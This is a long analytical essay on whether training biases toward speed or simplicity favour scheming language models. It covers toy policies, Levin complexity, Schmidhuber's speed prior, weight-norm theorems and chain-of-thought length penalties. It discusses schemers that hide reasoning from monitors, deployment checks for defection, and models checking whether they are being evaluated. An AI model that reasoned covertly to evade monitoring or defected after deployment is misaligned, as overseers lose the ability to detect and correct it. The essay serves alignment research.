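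Christiano considered his question useful mainly as an exercise, because nearly all realistic training methods strongly favor simplicity. It is also unclear whether they favor speed at all. A standard network passes every input through the same number of layers, so an easy question takes as much computation as a hard one. Hubinger describes this as "more of a hard cap than a soft bias". The fixed number of layers rules out some policies but does not favor any of the remaining ones over the others.

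With a cap of 3 units, the scheming policy could not finish its reasoning and would lose reward, while the other toy policies would be unaffected. With a cap of 5, all four could finish, so their running times would make no difference. Developers have to set the cap high enough for the hardest tasks, which leaves a schemer with spare time on easy ones. Suppose the cap is 5 and a hard task takes the direct policy all 5 units. A schemer with a fixed overhead of 3 would need 8 units for that task and exceed the cap, but it could still complete an ordinary task in 4.

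*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* proposes setting the cap as low as possible. The essay considers networks that can be run several times before each action. Developers would start training with a small number of runs and add a few more only if the model did badly. An honest model should succeed first, because a deceptive one has to do the same useful work plus some extra reasoning. Developers already have a reason to keep the number of runs low, since slower models complete fewer training episodes on the same budget.

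This method fails if the model has memory that lasts between episodes. The scheming policy could then use its 3 extra units once and store the conclusion. Over 1,000 episodes, its average time would be 1.003, less than the trigger policy's 1.01. The essay therefore recommends avoiding such memory. Carlsmith considers a different shortcut, in which the network's weights store the conclusion "do well in training". That conclusion would take up parameters, as a goal does. Gradient descent might also keep the conclusion, which improves performance, and discard the long-term goal that led to it. The model would then no longer be a schemer.

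A commenter on the behavioural selection model questioned whether speed belongs in the prior, arguing that slowness can count against a way of thinking only by lowering reward and is therefore a pressure on behaviour. The reply was that this is true in some cases, such as a penalty on long answers, but that a network's depth limits its reasoning whatever the reward, and that the details of gradient descent might also favour shorter chains of computation.

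A prior that favors fast policies gives a slower one a fixed handicap, while a difference in reward can accumulate throughout training. For an ideal Bayesian learner, an extra loss of 0.001 nats per example would cancel a 20-bit advantage after about 14,000 examples. Gradient descent may not behave like such a learner, but it does respond to differences in loss. If the schemer's extra reasoning fits into spare capacity and doesn't reduce reward, its only handicap is whatever bias gradient descent may have towards short computations.

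Training comes closer to penalizing running time when a model writes out its reasoning. Such a model can stop early on an easy question and continue on a hard one, so training can reward it for being brief. In his talk, Hubinger distinguishes this preference for low average time from a limit on the maximum, and he expects the preference to discourage deception on inputs with a quick and easy solution. On inputs that need a lot of complicated reasoning anyway, deception may still be the easiest option, so the model might be deceptive only some of the time.

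### The double descent objection

Hubinger's main objection to a speed prior is that it would make models generalise badly. His evidence is *double descent*, a pattern in how test error changes as networks get larger. In an experiment with language models trained to translate, error on new text first fell as the models grew, then rose as they began to overfit. It peaked at about the size where a model could first fit the training data almost perfectly, then fell again. A developer who wanted the fastest model that fits the data would choose that size and get the worst test performance of the models plotted.

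Hubinger's explanation is again that real-world data follow simple patterns, which need not be quick to compute. Larger models do better because they can use an algorithm that is simpler but takes more computation. He therefore predicts that developers will move away from speed and towards simplicity as they look for models that generalise better. He adds that almost every prior people invent to prevent deception favours something like a lookup table. A prior based only on running time has this defect, because a table of memorised training answers could be faster than any of the four toy policies.

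The translation experiment is weaker evidence about speed than Hubinger suggests. It varied the number of parameters, and a larger model of this kind also does more computation. The smallest model that fits therefore has fewer parameters and does less computation than the larger ones, and the graph cannot show which difference causes its poor results. One could equally use the experiment to argue against a preference for algorithms that use few parameters, which is the kind of simplicity Carlsmith thinks gradient descent most plausibly favours.

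Hubinger predicts that if networks became available to training in order of simplicity, the first one to fit the data would generalise best and double descent would disappear. Testing this could help settle the question. The objection applies mainly to an extreme speed prior, which chooses the fastest model that fits. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that a moderate preference for speed would do little harm to performance and would leave time for more training episodes. A moderate preference may be enough to select against a schemer if its overhead is large, but an overhead of 0.1 per cent would require a much stronger one.

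### Length penalties and unwritten reasoning

Reasoning models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer, and developers can subtract a little reward for each word of it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each word loses 0.0001 points. A schemer that writes 100 extra words about why it should cooperate loses 0.01 points per episode, which creates pressure in training towards a model that omits them. But the penalty applies only to written words, so a schemer that can do the same reasoning inside the network avoids it.

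Pressure to be brief may therefore hide reasoning instead of removing it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) studied three models whose chains of thought had become harder to monitor, in one case because the reasoning had been compressed. They made all three easier to monitor through further training that rewarded chains of thought for carrying information about the model's output. This suggests that a shorter chain of thought can leave out information that matters for predicting behaviour. The work measured monitoring and not the models' goals, so it does not test whether a length penalty makes schemers less likely.

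Recent models can do far more without writing out their working than earlier ones could. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The institute's researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

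These times measure how hard the problems are, not how long the network runs, but they give a sense of how the schemer's overhead has changed. If working out why to cooperate is as hard as a one-minute problem, it would have used about a sixth of what the earlier models could do without writing out their reasoning, and it uses about a fortieth of what GPT-6 Astra can do. A length penalty would not affect this step in either case, but the earlier models would have had much less capacity left for the task itself.

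Checking for opportunities may also add less computation than it once did. In one test before release, 凤凰网 reports, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs. If models that are not schemers routinely do this, a schemer's check is no longer entirely extra computation. Sabotage probably still requires a lot of computation. The institute found that models still struggle to keep specified content out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words, and it considers monitoring useful against misbehaviour that requires long reasoning.

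Further progress will probably reduce the relative amount of extra computation a schemer needs. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately after pre-training. Lower perplexity is a central aim of pre-training, so developers improve models' ability to reason without written steps even if they never train for it directly. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence for the same strong correlation.

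OpenAI also found that some architectural changes help. draganover notes that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its input through the same layers more than once. Looping raises the cap on sequential depth without adding parameters. It also lets a network reuse its planner, much as a program does, so a schemer could reason about cooperation on one pass and the task on the next without two copies of the planner. The extra passes still take time and count towards circuit size, but the number of weights no longer has to grow with the amount of reasoning.

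## Levin complexity and other mixtures of length and time

A prior over all programs cannot depend on running time alone. A program can contain any amount of unused code without running more slowly, so infinitely many programs have the same running time, and equal weights for all of them could not add up to 1. The review *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022) points out that a prior based on a Turing machine's step count also needs a term for simplicity.

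The standard combination is *Levin complexity*, written Kt, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced:

Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t(p) over all programs p that print x.

Here |p| is the program's length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps the program runs for. A program that is one bit shorter than another can take twice as long and still have the same score. For a policy, t is the running time per episode.

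### Universal search

The logarithm comes from *universal search*, which Levin published in 1973. It applies to problems where a computer can check an answer but nobody knows which program would find one. In phase i of the search, the computer runs every program p of at most i bits from the beginning, for at most 2^(i−|p|) steps, where |p| is the program's length in bits. If none of them produces a correct answer, phase i + 1 gives each of these programs twice as many steps.

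A program p that needs t steps finishes in phase i if t ≤ 2^(i−|p|), or equivalently |p| + log₂ t ≤ i. The search therefore finishes programs in order of their Levin scores, rounded up. A 10-bit program that needs 64 steps and a 13-bit program that needs 8 both finish in phase 16. Unlike K, Kt is computable, because once one program has printed x, only finitely many runs could still produce a lower score.

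Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* states Levin's search method for any prior P over programs, giving program p up to 2^i × P(p) steps in phase i. *Frontier Search*, by Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues, says that Levin's version takes at most 2^(|p|+1) × t steps in total, where |p| is the length of the fastest program that solves the problem and t is the number of steps that program takes. For a 40-bit program, this limit is about two trillion times the program's own running time.

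### Schmidhuber's speed prior

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, turned the phases into a probability distribution. His earlier report *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* explains the reasoning. He wanted the total probability of everything that takes longer than t steps to compute to be inversely proportional to t. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so it gets half the probability:

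S(x) = the sum over phases i of 2^−i × (the sum of 2^−|p| over programs p that print x in phase i).

One can sample from this distribution by tossing a coin until it lands heads and, if that takes i tosses, running a program for at most 2^i steps. Further tosses supply the program's bits, and the remaining allowance is halved each time the program reads another bit.

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that, up to a constant factor, S(x) equals the sum of 2^(−2|p|) / t(p) over all programs p that print x. An extra bit divides a program's weight by four because it delays the program by one phase, which halves the weight, and halves the weight again within each phase. The paper also defines a variant, S_Kt, that gives each program weight 2^(−|p|) / t(p), so that length counts only once, as in Kt.

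Despite its name, Schmidhuber's speed prior favors the scheming policy more than description length does. The scheming policy is 20 bits shorter than the direct policy but takes four times as long to run. The odds in favor of the scheming policy are 2²⁰ to one under description length, 2¹⁸ to one under S_Kt, and 2³⁸ to one under Schmidhuber's prior.

Under both speed priors, a program's share of the total provably shrinks towards zero as a sequence gets longer if its running time grows faster than that of some rival. A schemer that is always four times slower than the direct policy therefore keeps its share. The result would matter if a schemer reviewed its whole history in every episode, so that episode n took n units of time. Its total time after n episodes would be about n²/2 units, compared with n for the direct policy, and under S_Kt it would lose its 20-bit lead after about two million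 episodes.

Filan and colleagues also proved the first general limits on how badly a speed prior can predict. Suppose some program can estimate the probabilities of a data source in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data. The expected loss of a predictor based on S_Kt then exceeds that of a predictor that knows the source by at most

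2D + 2√(L × D),

where L is the informed predictor's loss and D grows only with the logarithm of the number of predictions. If the source is deterministic, L is zero. For a sequence that a 40-bit program prints at one symbol per step, the limit over a million symbols is 2 × ln 2 × (40 + 20), or about 83 errors. Filan and colleagues proved a similar limit for Schmidhuber's prior, but only for deterministic sequences, and they suspect that it does not hold for random ones.

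A limit on the number of errors is weak protection against schemers. It doesn't restrict when the errors happen or how much harm they do, and a schemer may need to defect only once.

Neither prior is practical to compute. The methods in the paper take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for S_Kt, and no polynomial-time method can approximate either one closely on all strings. If a fast program could approximate S_Kt this well, another fast program could use it to print whichever symbol had the lower predicted probability at each step. The predictor would then be wrong every time, which contradicts the limit on its errors.

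### Scores with a logarithmic charge for time

Each score in the table is a toy policy's length plus the logarithm of its running time. The scores leave out length and running time that all the policies share. If one unit of time were a billion steps, every score would rise by about 30 bits and the differences between them would stay the same.

| Policy | Added length | log₂ of running time | Kt score |
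|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Proxy | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Direct | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Trigger | 90 | 0.01 | about 90 |

Levin complexity ranks the policies in the same order as description length. If these are the only candidates and each has weight 2^−Kt, the scheming policy's probability is about 89 per cent, down from about 97 per cent under description length.

Let T be the scheming policy's running time. The scheming policy loses to the direct policy only if 20 + log₂ T is more than 40, which means T must exceed 2²⁰, or about a million. If the direct policy took one second per episode, the scheming policy would have to take more than 12 days. It loses to the proxy policy if it takes more than 32 times as long. A logarithmic penalty for time therefore mostly preserves the ranking by description length, because any plausible amount of extra reasoning adds only a few bits.

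This depends on counting length at full weight. Sun and colleagues argue that length should get more weight when someone wants a compact description and less when they will run the program often. For the second case, they suggest replacing |p| with a root of |p|. With a square root, the scores are 5.0 for the proxy policy, 6.3 for the direct policy, 6.5 for the scheming policy and 9.5 for the trigger policy, so the direct policy narrowly beats the scheming one.

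If the measure takes the square root of length, however, the shared parts no longer cancel. If the world model and the planner take 10,000 bits, another bit adds only about 0.005 to the root. The scheming policy's two doublings of running time then outweigh a difference of roughly 400 bits, so it ranks last, behind even the trigger policy.

### Scores with a linear charge

A linear time penalty adds the same amount for each unit of running time, as a penalty on each written word does. If that amount is c bits, a policy's score is its length plus c times its running time.

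| Policy | Score | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 20 + 4c | 24 | 32 | 60 | 140 |
| Proxy | 25 + c | 26 | 28 | 35 | 55 |
| Direct | 40 + c | 41 | 43 | 50 | 70 |
| Trigger | 90 + 1.01c | 91 | 93 | 100 | 120 |

The scheming policy scores worse than the proxy policy when 20 + 4c > 25 + c, or c > 5/3. It scores worse than the direct policy when c > 20/3, and worse than the trigger policy when c exceeds about 23. The proxy policy scores 15 bits better than the direct policy for every value of c, so no time penalty helps the intended goal against a shorter proxy.

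These thresholds also depend on the invented overhead of 3 units. If the overhead were 0.1 per cent, as Carlsmith estimates, the scheming policy would have a running time of 1.001. It would then lose to the proxy policy only when c exceeded 5,000, and to the direct policy only when c exceeded 20,000.

Carlsmith nevertheless expects the schemer's extra reasoning to outweigh the advantage of its simpler goal. By his figures, the schemer is favored only if saving a given percentage of the parameters matters more than a thousand times as much as saving the same percentage of the computation. He finds it strange to expect this without further argument.

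### Storing a fact or working it out again

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* focuses on the balance between length and time. It presents three designs as short programs that use the same planner and background knowledge.

| Design | What its program adds | What it does in each episode besides planning for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A rule for finding the goal that fits the current environment | Applies the rule |
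| Simple deceptive | The simplest possible goal, and a way to plan for the current environment and the outside world together | Plans for the outside world and works out what the environment rewards |
| Fast deceptive | The honest design's rule, the simplest goal and a check for deployment | Runs the check and applies the rule |

The "honest" design is not necessarily aligned. It pursues a proxy that fits the training environment but may fail elsewhere, so it covers both the direct and the proxy policy. The simple deceptive design corresponds to the scheming policy, and the fast deceptive design corresponds to the trigger policy.

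The fast deceptive design is slightly longer and slower than the honest one, so it scores worse however length and time are weighted. The essay concludes that training will not produce it through inductive bias alone, though it could still arise in other ways if the path of training matters. The simple deceptive design can be shorter than the honest one but is slower, so the comparison depends on the *exchange rate*, the amount of running time that counts as much as one bit of length. The scheming policy is 20 bits shorter than the direct policy but takes 3 more units of time, so it scores better if the exchange rate is above 0.15 units per bit.

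In effect, the honest design stores a fact about what to pursue, while the simple deceptive design works it out again in every episode. The essay's author guesses that storing the fact usually takes less computation, because searching for it means considering several wrong candidates. For example, a program that plays a board game by search examines far fewer moves if it also has a network that suggests good ones. The network makes the program longer, and training has to find its contents over many runs.

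The author's evidence comes from chess programs. Programmers have improved the programs' play on a fixed computing budget so much that matching a few years of better heuristics through computation alone takes an exponential increase. This shows that stored knowledge can replace a great deal of search. It does not show how much extra length is worth a given saving in time during training, because nobody counted the bits in those heuristics, and human programmers may not weigh length against time as gradient descent does.

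Whether storing a fact adds less complexity than working it out also depends on how the measure penalizes time. Finding a k-bit fact by trying every possibility takes up to 2^k attempts. Under Kt, this adds about k bits if one attempt takes about as long as the rest of the episode's work, which is roughly what storing the fact adds. Any clue that shortens the search makes working the fact out add less. Under a linear time penalty, blind search adds about c × 2^k bits, far more than storing does unless the fact is very short or c is tiny. But a schemer already has a good world model, which may let it work out what its developers want in a few steps instead of searching blindly. The author's guess is therefore most convincing for facts that are hard to infer, and the developers' wishes may not be among them.

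The author also considers whether a search could find a faster search, which could find a faster one still, so that working things out would take less computation at every level. The author doubts this, partly because the outer search could probably have found the better method itself with a little more effort, and partly because nothing similar seems to happen in nature.

Carlsmith makes a related argument that does not rely on a prior. He imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years, one out of love for the work and the other for money to spend on paperclips. The first seems likely to stack better, because they would have developed tastes and habits suited to bricks. Similarly, a model with many stored heuristics for its task might earn more reward than a schemer that reasons its way to the task from a distant goal. Carlsmith considers the argument speculative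 and gives it little weight.

### Raising the thinking time gradually

The essay proposes adding runs of the network only while performance is poor, which limited budgets already encourage. If a project has T runs in total and uses k of them per episode, going from k to k + 1 reduces the number of episodes by T / (k(k + 1)). With a million runs, going from one run per episode to two removes 500,000 episodes, while going from nine to ten removes only about 11,000. A limited budget is therefore a much weaker reason to avoid adding a run when the model already uses many per episode.

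If the time limit on the toy policies rose one unit at a time from 1 to 4, the direct and proxy policies would succeed immediately, and training would stop before the scheming policy had enough time. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* gives reasons to doubt that this would work in practice. It would probably take too much computation, and the steps would have to be small enough that no two kinds of model became possible at the same step. "Good performance" is also a vague stopping point, and two designs might be only a few steps of gradient descent apart.

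The size of the steps is a serious problem if the schemer needs only slightly more computation than the honest model. Suppose the honest model needs computation equal to 10 runs and the schemer needs 0.1 per cent more, or 10.01 runs. If developers add whole runs, a limit of 10 allows the honest model but not the schemer. But if the honest model needs 10.3 runs, both models first succeed at 11. By the essay's reasoning, training then picks the simplest program that fits within the limit, which may be the schemer.

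### Objections from readers

Several readers questioned the three designs. All three assume a planner that works with any goal, and one reader doubted that gradient descent would find one. The author replied that any planner needs some minimum space, and that a goal made of many heuristics would strengthen the argument because it would take up more space.

Another reader proposed a fourth design, which stores a deployment check and a simple goal but works out the intended goal in each episode. With the toy figures, it would need 20 + 30 = 50 bits, which is more than the direct policy's 40, but it would be shorter than the direct policy if the intended goal took 60 bits. The author answered that if the intended goal is so easy to work out, an honest model can work it out too. A customer-service model could have the rule "find out what people here want and do it". A model that wants paperclips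 would have to work out why it should care before reaching the same conclusion. The reader eventually agreed that the fourth design must be slower or more complex than an honest model that does the same lookup.

That reply depends on the honest rule being short. The reader had pointed out that, even in English, a wish for some particular thing takes fewer words to state than a wish to discover the environment's aims. The deceptive design could then still be shorter overall, and which design the measure favors would again depend on the exchange rate between length and time.

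Another objection was that the argument leaves out some models. For example, a model trained to guard diamonds might learn that its developers judge it by camera images, and fool the cameras when it can. The reader could not think of a speed prior that would rule this out. The author agreed that the argument does not apply, since such a model is not hiding another goal. It behaves more like a model with a proxy goal.

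Readers also discussed how to make time part of training. The author had written that ordinary gradients cannot adjust how many times a network runs. One reader cited a method that lets gradient descent adjust the stopping time. The network outputs a probability of stopping after each run, and the final answer is an average of the runs' outputs weighted by those probabilities. The author worried that later runs could produce larger outputs to cancel out their low weights. The reader thought this would be difficult because all the runs share the same parameters, but the author suggested that a network could count its runs and adjust its outputs to match.

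### Measuring the exchange rate

An experiment could measure the exchange rate between length and time by training many small networks on a task that depends on a k-bit rule. The rule would be the same in every training example, so a network could store it, but each input would also contain clues from which the network could work out the rule in s steps. After training, the researchers would change the clues to imply a different rule. A network that had stored the old rule would keep using it, while one that worked the rule out each time would switch.

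For each k, the researchers would find the value of s at which half the networks stored the rule. If that value grew in proportion to k, training's penalty on time would be roughly linear. If it doubled with each extra bit, the penalty would be logarithmic, as in Kt. Some networks might store the rule only because storing is easier to learn first. To check for this, the researchers could start some runs from networks that already stored the rule and others from networks that already worked it out, then see whether both groups reached the same threshold.

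The 2022 essay suggests that the exchange rate could be measured with models close to those available at the time, but the only evidence it offers about the rate is the intuition about search and the chess comparison. A year later, Carlsmith invited readers who knew more about network architectures to try to make his own estimate more rigorous. No published experiment appears to have measured the rate since.

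## What small weights measure

Nobody has measured how training trades length against time, but most developers impose one penalty deliberately, on large weights. The usual method is *weight decay*. After each training step, the training program multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1, such as 0.9999. A weight that does nothing to reduce the loss then halves about every 7,000 steps. A useful weight settles where the gradient pushes it away from zero as fast as the decay pulls it back. The total size of the weights is the *weight norm*,

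‖θ‖ₚᵖ = the sum of |θᵢ|ᵖ over all weights θᵢ,

where p is usually 2, which gives the sum of squares. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, lists other features of training that encourage small weights, including the randomness of SGD and the practice of stopping early. Weight decay can also make a network that has memorised its training data begin to generalise without any new examples.

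A preference for small weights favours functions that a network can compute with small weights, and the architecture determines which functions those are. Recent theorems show that the smallest possible weight norm corresponds to program length in looped networks, circuit size in deep networks, and the length of a logical formula in two-layer networks.

### Looped networks and program length

Musat's theorem concerns looped transformers that add one position of working space on each pass, until a designated neuron signals a stop. The weights have constant precision, meaning that every weight is a whole-number multiple of a small step δ, up to a fixed maximum. For a function f with description length K(f),

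(smallest ‖θ‖ₚᵖ that computes f) / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

Every non-zero weight is at least δ in size, so it adds at least 1 to the left side. The norm therefore limits N, the number of non-zero weights. Each weight's value encodes only a few bits, but its position encodes more, since choosing one of about N positions takes log₂ N bits. N weights can thus encode about N × log₂ N bits, so a K-bit program needs roughly K / log₂ K weights.

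To prove that no network can do better, Musat turns networks into programs. Removing every neuron whose incoming weights are all zero leaves at most about N neurons, so no weight matrix has more than about N rows or columns. A program can list the non-zero weights row by row, using log₂ N bits for each column number and a few more for each value. A fixed piece of code then simulates the network from the list. The whole program takes N × log₂ N bits plus a term proportional to N, so a network with a small norm always has a short program.

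The other half of the proof turns programs into networks. Musat encodes a program's n bits in the pattern of zeros and non-zeros in a square matrix. A matrix with b rows and k non-zero entries allows at least (b²/k)ᵏ patterns, which is enough to encode n bits when b is about n / (log₂ n)² and k approaches n / log₂ n. A circuit uses a row counter and a column counter to read out each entry in turn. Its number of weights is proportional to b, which becomes negligible compared with k as n grows. A fixed set of additional weights makes the transformer imitate a universal Turing machine, which runs the program.

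The convergence is slow. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights of the smallest size, while Musat's construction uses about 375,000. At a trillion bits, the construction still uses about twice as many as the formula gives. A better construction might exist at these sizes, but the theorem doesn't provide one. A ratio near 1 also permits large absolute errors, so the theorem can't establish which of two policies has the smaller norm when their programs differ by only 20 bits, as the scheming and direct policies do. The invariance theorem, by contrast, limits the disagreement between two programming languages to a fixed number of bits.

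Suppose the formula did hold exactly. In a model of a million bits, the direct policy's extra 20 bits would add about one weight of the smallest size. If each such weight halved a model's prior probability, the scheming policy would be about twice as likely as the direct policy, not a million times as likely. Stronger weight decay would restore the larger gap. Musat considers training that minimises

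−log₂ P(data | f) + λ × (smallest norm that computes f)

and proves that the best solution compresses the data as well, in the limit, as the best solution under the prior 2^−K. This requires λ, the strength of the decay, to grow with the logarithm of the task's complexity. Developers don't know that complexity, so they have no direct way to set λ to this value.

### Deep networks and circuit size

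In most networks, unlike looped ones, each layer has its own weights. In a residual network, or ResNet, each layer adds its output to a running total, as the layers of a transformer do. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026; first appeared in 2025) compares the size of a ResNet's weights with the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in a circuit that approximates the same function.

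Jacot's measure differs from the norm that weight decay reduces, because it counts each weight in proportion to its influence on the output. A simplified version is

R(θ) = the sum of |θᵢ| × (typical change in the output per unit change in θᵢ).

By a rough calculation, a network needs only about R²/ε² of its connections to keep its output within ε of the original. These connections translate into a circuit of about that size, apart from logarithmic factors. Jacot proves a version of this with a more complicated R. Conversely, a ResNet can imitate a circuit by replacing AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum and NOT with a change of sign, each of which takes only a few neurons.

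The match is loose because translating a circuit to a ResNet and back can square the number of gates. If the smallest circuit for a task has 1,000 gates, finding the ResNet with the lowest R would guarantee only a circuit of at most about a million gates, ignoring constants. The scheming policy's circuit may be four times as large as the direct policy's, but that difference is far too small for the theorem to imply that the direct policy has the lower R. Jacot suspects that the worst case arises only when a circuit's intermediate steps are highly irregular, and gives a much tighter match for functions built up from smooth pieces. R also depends on smoothness, so a function that jumps suddenly can need large weights even if its circuit is small.

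Jacot also identifies the tasks on which choosing the smallest circuit works worse than choosing the shortest program. These are tasks whose solution has a running time much greater than its program length. The schemer Hubinger describes is this kind of solution, because it has a short goal and derives everything else from that goal each time it runs.

### Two-layer networks and logical formulas

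Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, establish an exact match between weight norm and formula length for a much simpler network. It has two layers and takes bits as inputs, and every first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden neuron checks a clause, such as "input 1 is on and input 3 is off", and the output is on if any clause is true. This kind of formula, an OR of several ANDs, is called a *disjunctive normal form*, or DNF. Each setting of the weights corresponds to one such formula, apart from the order of the clauses and an option to reverse the output. Each mention of an input in the formula takes one non-zero first-layer weight, so the smallest first-layer norm for a function equals the length of its shortest such formula, with no unknown constant.

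The match makes the effect of weight decay easy to calculate. In Mingard (2025), *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that reports the same work in more detail, decay of strength λ multiplies a function's probability by roughly e^(−λ × formula length). Experiments on functions of seven inputs agreed with this. The training method was a random search that almost always rejected changes that increased the error. Weight decay also made it slightly less likely to accept changes that increased the norm. When the task was to compute the parity of four inputs (1 if an odd number of them are on), the network with weight decay found the shortest formula exactly, with all eight of its clauses. Decay didn't help with the parity of five or more inputs. For the parity of all seven, extra training data made the test accuracy worse, because the network was so strongly biased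 against the right function.

Parity also shows how much the measures can differ. In the shortest formula for the parity of k inputs, inputs appear k × 2^(k−1) times, which is 32 for four inputs, 448 for seven and more than ten million for twenty. A circuit can combine twenty inputs one after another with 76 gates, and a program needs only a short loop for any number of inputs. By these measures, parity is extremely complex for a two-layer network, fairly simple for a deep one and very simple for a looped one.

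### Storing a routine once or four times

The same difference between architectures affects schemers. Suppose the toy policies' shared planner is a routine of 1,000 operations, and storing each operation adds one unit to the weight norm. The direct policy runs the routine once per episode, while the scheming policy, which takes four times as long, runs it four times in a row.

| Architecture | Direct policy | Scheming policy |
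|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer | 1,000 units | 1,000 units |
| Standard transformer that writes out its reasoning | 1,000 units | 1,000 to 4,000 units |
| Standard transformer that answers in one pass | 1,000 units | 4,000 units |

The table leaves out the goals and the few weights that control repetition. A looped transformer reuses the routine as a program would, so the schemer's shorter goal could determine which model is simpler. A standard transformer that answers in one pass needs a separate copy of the routine for each use, as a circuit does, and the 3,000 extra units far outweigh the 20 bits saved by the shorter goal.

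A transformer that writes out its reasoning falls in between. It applies all its layers for every word it writes, so it can run the routine, write down the result, read it back and run the routine again with the same weights. Musat treats this as another form of looping, and cites proofs that it lets a transformer run any program. But the model has to put each intermediate result into words before starting again from the first layer. If it doesn't write down a result before the next step, it needs another copy of the routine in its later layers. A schemer that did two of its four rounds of reasoning in each pass would need 2,000 units.

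In this middle case, small weights favour a schemer that writes down its motives, where developers can read and train against them. A schemer that hides its reasoning needs larger weights. Looping removes this trade-off because the network can repeat the routine without writing anything. This matters in practice because, as Musat notes, developers are increasingly adopting looped architectures.

The example assumes that a schemer's extra reasoning uses machinery the model needs anyway. Carlsmith gives reasons for and against this. People can reason towards almost any goal they are given, often succeeding on the first try, and an AI system that matched them would presumably need a similarly reusable ability. But people also rely heavily on habits and impulses. A trader with good rules of thumb for the bond market will often do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade.

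If a model handles its tasks through rules like these, a schemer may have no suitable routine to reuse, and the weights that implement scheming would increase the norm even in a looped network. Carlsmith adds that such a model's values and skills may be mixed together, so turning it into a schemer could require changes throughout the network as well as a new goal.

### Extra reasoning as a constraint on the weights

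Pope, Belrose's co-author on the essay about counting arguments, argues that thinking in terms of parameters counts against deceptive alignment. Each computation a network performs requires some of its weights to have particular values, so adding a step reduces the number of weight settings that carry out the computation.

Pope illustrates this with an image generator that draws a llama in its early layers, then deletes it and draws the picture the user asked for. Far more networks have early layers that do nothing in particular, because requiring those layers to draw any llama at all rules out more weight settings than the choice of llama adds. Counting only the possible llamas would make such generators seem common, and Pope thinks the counting argument for schemers makes the same mistake. A schemer has to hold a long-term goal and reason from it to the conclusion that it should do well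 in training. Many goals lead to that conclusion, but the circuits for this reasoning still use up weights that a more direct model leaves free.

The same reasoning favours short, parallel computations. In a ten-layer network, a circuit whose six steps must occupy consecutive layers can start in any of five places. Two independent three-step circuits have the same total number of steps, but each can start in any of eight places, which allows 64 combinations. A schemer's reasoning is partly sequential, so this bias would count against schemers as well.

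Hubinger replied that the comparison leaves out the difficulty of working out how to do well in training. A model that aims directly at success in training has to store a specification of what counts as success, while a schemer can derive one from its long-term goal. Hubinger was unsure which of the two is more likely, but thought both were probably more likely than an aligned model.

This reply succeeds only if the information a schemer leaves out takes more weights than the reasoning it adds. By Carlsmith's narrower estimate, a simpler goal takes at most 50 fewer parameters. A circuit that works out why to cooperate would surely need more than that, unless the model already had most of it for other purposes. So for a network that answers in one pass, Pope has the stronger case. Pope's argument is much weaker for a looped network with a general planner, which can do the extra reasoning with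 weights it already has.

### What gradient descent finds

Musat's theorem describes the smallest norm that any network of the right kind could have, not the norm of the network that training produces. Jacot also leaves gradient descent for later work, but reports early investigations which suggest that few barriers separate good solutions from bad ones. They also suggest that the main difficulty would be escaping saddle points, where the gradient is zero although the loss could still fall.

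Training can miss the simplest solution. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss a network that has to learn the parity of an unknown subset of its inputs. The subset is easy to find from examples using linear algebra, but neural networks struggle to learn it. Dmitry says that gradient descent provably cannot find the most efficient solution, and that training favours the most efficient solution reachable by small changes from the current one. A schemer could therefore have the smallest norm of all the candidates in a looped network and still be out of reach, or training could reach it early and stay there.

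Ordinary training may also stop far from the best solution. A participant in the debate with Pope pointed out that a small network reaches a much lower loss by learning from a larger network's outputs than by training from scratch on the data. Researchers can avoid some of these doubts by measuring the norms of fine-tuned networks directly, without assuming training has found the minimum.

Musat also doubts that random weights favour short programs in looped networks as strongly as the theorem might suggest, which is a question about parameter volume rather than the smallest norm. Musat draws all the weights independently from the same distribution and lets the network grow. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm falls to zero. If the expected number stays finite, almost every network drawn produces no output. Musat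 leaves open whether the first case might still give a sensible prior over programs.

A prior based on the smallest norm itself cannot assign probabilities that add up to 1, because the number of functions with K-bit programs grows roughly as 2^K, while their penalty grows only with K / log₂ K. Mingard and colleagues did find a strong preference for simple functions in earlier experiments, but they used random networks without loops.

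### A bound for unfamiliar inputs

Most theory about generalisation assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training data, which is the wrong assumption for a model that misbehaves only after deployment. *From SLT to AIT*, a 2025 essay by Lucius Bushnaq of the AI interpretability company Goodfire, derives a limit on prediction errors that holds for inputs from any source and in any order.

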